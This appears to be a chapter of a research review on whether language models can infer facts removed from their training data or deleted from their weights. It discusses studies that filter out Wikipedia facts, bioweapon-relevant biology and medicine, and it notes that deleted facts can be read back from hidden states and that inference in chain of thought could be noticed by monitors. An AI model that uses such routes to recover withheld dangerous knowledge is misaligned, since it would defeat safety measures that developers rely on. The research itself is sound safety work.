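After gradient ascent, the researchers also translated the model's hidden state at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. The first word of the deleted answer rose rapidly in this ranking in the middle layers. Someone with access to the hidden states might therefore recover a deleted fact without any supporting facts, much as Hernandez and colleagues could read the right capital from a model that was giving the wrong one.

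## Leaving facts out of the training data

Training a model without a fact is the most direct test of how connected its knowledge is. If the remaining facts richly support one another, the model should sometimes be able to infer the missing one. A correct answer could also be a guess, or come from a statement of the fact that the researchers failed to remove. Deleting a fact from a trained model is a less direct test, because the model may still hold the fact and only have stopped stating it. Training a model from scratch for each experiment is expensive, so the models are small by current standards.

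### Removing the sentences that state a fact

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained two pairs of GPT-2-style models, one pair on English Wikipedia and the other on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and freely licensed texts. In each pair, they left the text about chosen facts out of one model's training data. They did this to test influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer, but the models also show what happens when facts are missing.

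The facts came from a multiple-choice benchmark with 7,731 facts and about 32 possible answers per question on average. Each fact has three wordings, such as "X was born in Y" and "The birthplace of X is Y". A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three wordings. The comparison covered facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences, so that the unfiltered model had a fair chance to learn them.

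For each of these facts that the unfiltered model knew, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, including under other names. If an entity appeared in fewer than 30,000 sentences, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it without the other. This removed 1.2% of Wikipedia's sentences, and they trained a new model on the rest.

| | Wikipedia | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|
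| Facts tested | 3,221 | 601 |
| Known to the unfiltered model | 659 | 113 |
| Known to both models | 398 | 61 |
| Known only to the unfiltered model | 261 | 52 |
| Known only to the filtered model | 158 | 30 |

Overall accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3% on Wikipedia and from 18.8% to 15.1% on Common Corpus. These figures understate the effect. On Wikipedia, the filtered model missed 40% of the facts that the unfiltered model got right, but 158 newly correct answers offset much of the loss. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the new answers to reduced competition between options. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the training text, the model can choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

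### Inference, guesses and missed sentences

The filtered Wikipedia model still got 398 of the 659 facts right. Inference could explain this, but so could a tendency to give common answers. A model that always ranks London first as a birthplace will be right about everyone born in London. The researchers estimated the chance rate at 0.04%, but that assumes three independent guesses per fact, and a model with such a tendency would give the same answer all three times.

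The unfiltered model's other answers help estimate how much this matters. It got about 8% of the remaining 4,510 facts right, although their entities rarely or never appear together in Wikipedia. If it could also get about 8% of the tested facts right without learning them from the removed sentences, that would account for about 270 of the 398. This estimate is rough, because the model may have learned some of the 4,510 facts from a few sentences.

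The filter also missed some statements, since it looks for names and their known variants and can overlook sentences that refer to an entity only by a pronoun or a description. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may be incomplete, and cite a 2025 study by Christoph and colleagues in which models recalled some facts that had no matching sentence. Christoph and colleagues attributed this partly to preferences for certain answers and partly to transfer from related facts. Only the transfer would be inference, and the recalled facts alone do not show how much transfer occurred.

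The filter removed nearly every sentence that mentioned less common entities, so the model could hardly infer missing facts about them. For example, it could not have inferred a person's birthplace from information about their parents or school. The filter left most of the other text in place only for very common entities, such as France.

Influence functions offer another way to see what the models relied on. The score of a training sentence $z$ for a question $q$ is

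$$I(z,q) = g_q^{T} H^{-1} g_z,$$

where $g_q$ and $g_z$ are the gradients for the question and the sentence. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. Without $H$, the score simply compares two gradients, much like the GradSim measure that Qin and colleagues used to predict the side effects of editing.

Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact that the Wikipedia model lost through filtering, 19% mentioned both entities and 66% mentioned just one. This fits the idea that models rely heavily on how familiar an answer is. However, the researchers sorted sentences by the names and phrases in them, not by what they implied, so these figures don't show whether a sentence about Paris that never mentions France contains a supporting fact. Their scoring also favoured very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

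### Removing a whole subject

Developers can also leave out an entire subject as a safety measure. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology relevant to biological weapons. They compiled 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on these documents and kept the ones it labeled harmless. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens.

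| Model | Removed subject, multiple choice | Removed subject, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on the removed subject. Both filtered models scored about that when they had to judge each option on its own, but ten points higher on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Perhaps they used general biology to rule out wrong options, which would be a modest kind of inference. They could also have used clues in the wording. In the original benchmark, always choosing the longest option gives the right answer 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, but this may not have removed every clue.

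Filtering removed the models' knowledge of the subject, but they could still answer questions about it when the prompt included the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well on these questions, as did the unfiltered one.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data while trying to keep biology. Their classifier judged individual tokens, so they could cut a medical phrase and keep the rest of the document. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In another, they replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

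The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects. When they answered health questions in their own words, their scores for correctness were at most about a tenth of the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always used them wrongly. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues' models, they had no passage containing the answer.

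The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the model trained with placeholders. If larger models were getting better at reconstructing medicine from biology, we would expect the gap to shrink eventually. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could still shrink in much larger models, which might learn from the few examples that escape the filter.

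These experiments are a poor test of whether a model can infer a single missing fact, because removing a whole subject also removes the related facts the model would need. A model that has read nothing about the Weasleys cannot work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings, however well it reasons. Near-chance scores in medicine show that the rest of the training text did not make up for the loss of the subject, but a model trained on the other medical facts might still infer a missing one.

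A filter that is too narrow misses some of the text it is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from short phrases in otherwise English documents. In their own experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. If a model answers a few questions about a removed subject correctly, it may have learned the answers from text that the filter missed.

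None of the filtered models in these three studies was a reasoning model. This is a serious limitation because current models can reliably combine short chains of known facts when they write out the steps. A filtered reasoning model might therefore infer a missing fact that these models could not, if its training data still contained the supporting facts. Rathi and Radford expect that advanced models would have to do much of this inference in their chain of thought, which would make it easier for monitoring systems to notice.

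### Indirect evidence in grammar

Language models can learn some grammatical patterns from sentences that do not contain them. A model that has learned one such pattern should prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself". In 2024, Patil and colleagues removed the sentences that directly showed a given pattern from a Wikipedia corpus, and found that models trained on the remaining text could often still learn it.

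In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences that make this possible. (They are not the group that studied knowledge neurons.) They examined 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they used influence functions to rank the training sentences and set aside those that showed the pattern directly. They treated the 60,000 most influential of the rest as indirect evidence, then trained new models without them.

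Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 patterns in all five models they tested, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing the indirect evidence for a different pattern lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the chosen sentences helped with their own pattern, not just with grammar in general. These sentences often shared part of that pattern's structure.

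Dai and colleagues kept the direct examples in the training data throughout this experiment, so their results show only that indirect evidence helps. The evidence that it can be enough on its own comes from the earlier filtering studies. It is not always enough, because in a 2024 experiment by Oba and colleagues, models learned how to use invented words from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

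Sindlinger and colleagues also filtered out grammatical patterns. At their largest training size, this lowered accuracy by 7 to 32 points, compared with three or four points for facts. The larger drop doesn't show that grammar depends more on direct evidence than facts do, because the models knew only about a fifth of the tested facts to begin with, so they had fewer points to lose. The filtered model retained 60% of the known facts, compared with 53% of the correct answers on reflexive pronouns such as "himself". On a test with two options, a model would retain about half its correct answers by guessing.

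The filter for reflexive pronouns was also unusually severe because it removed sentences by matching the pronouns, so the model had hardly any chance to learn what "himself" means. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model choose between "himself" and "herself", but only if it has learned both words.

In an older experiment, however, learning "a robin is a bird" did not make a language model assign a higher probability to "robins can fly". A person who knows that most birds fly would make this inference.

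The two results are compatible. A grammatical pattern recurs with thousands of words, so weight changes that help a model predict one sentence also help it predict many others. A single sentence about robins teaches the model to continue "a robin is", but doesn't necessarily change what it predicts after "robins can". Similarly, in the fine-tuning experiments, models learned a conclusion along with a new fact mainly when the same change in the weights produced both.

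### Arbitrary and constrained facts

Some facts cannot be inferred however well a model connects its knowledge. For example, a person's job, parents and home town do not reveal their birthday. Other facts can be worked out from related ones. Elements have consecutive atomic numbers, so if astatine is 85 and francium is 87, the element between them must be 86. Many facts can only be narrowed down, such as a country's capital, which is almost always one of its own cities.

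A person's birthday can't usually be inferred from other facts, so a filtered model's failure to name it is no evidence that the model stores facts separately. If the model does name the right day, the filter probably missed something. Sindlinger and colleagues' overall figures combine different kinds of facts, such as birthplaces and capitals, so they cannot show whether facts that can be narrowed down from related ones survived filtering more often.

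Arbitrary facts would make a good control in a more precise experiment, because they can't be inferred from other facts. Researchers could remove the sentences that state a set of arbitrary facts and a set of constrained ones, keep everything else, and check that the model still knows the supporting facts. The share of arbitrary facts the model still got right would show how many correct answers come from guesses and missed sentences. If the model got a larger share of the constrained facts right, with equally common answers and equally thorough filtering for both sets, the difference would be evidence of inference. Asking the questions with and without chain of thought would show whether the model needs to write out the steps.

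*Connecting the Dots* came close to this design by fine-tuning models on distances to cities identified by code names. The paper invented the link between each code name and its city, so the training data could not contain a statement of that link that a filter had missed.

For a developer who wants to withhold a fact, whether it can be inferred from related facts matters more than how well the model reasons. Removing every statement of a birthday from the training data is enough to protect it. But if every statement that radon is element 86 were removed, anyone could still work out the number by asking the model about the neighbouring elements.
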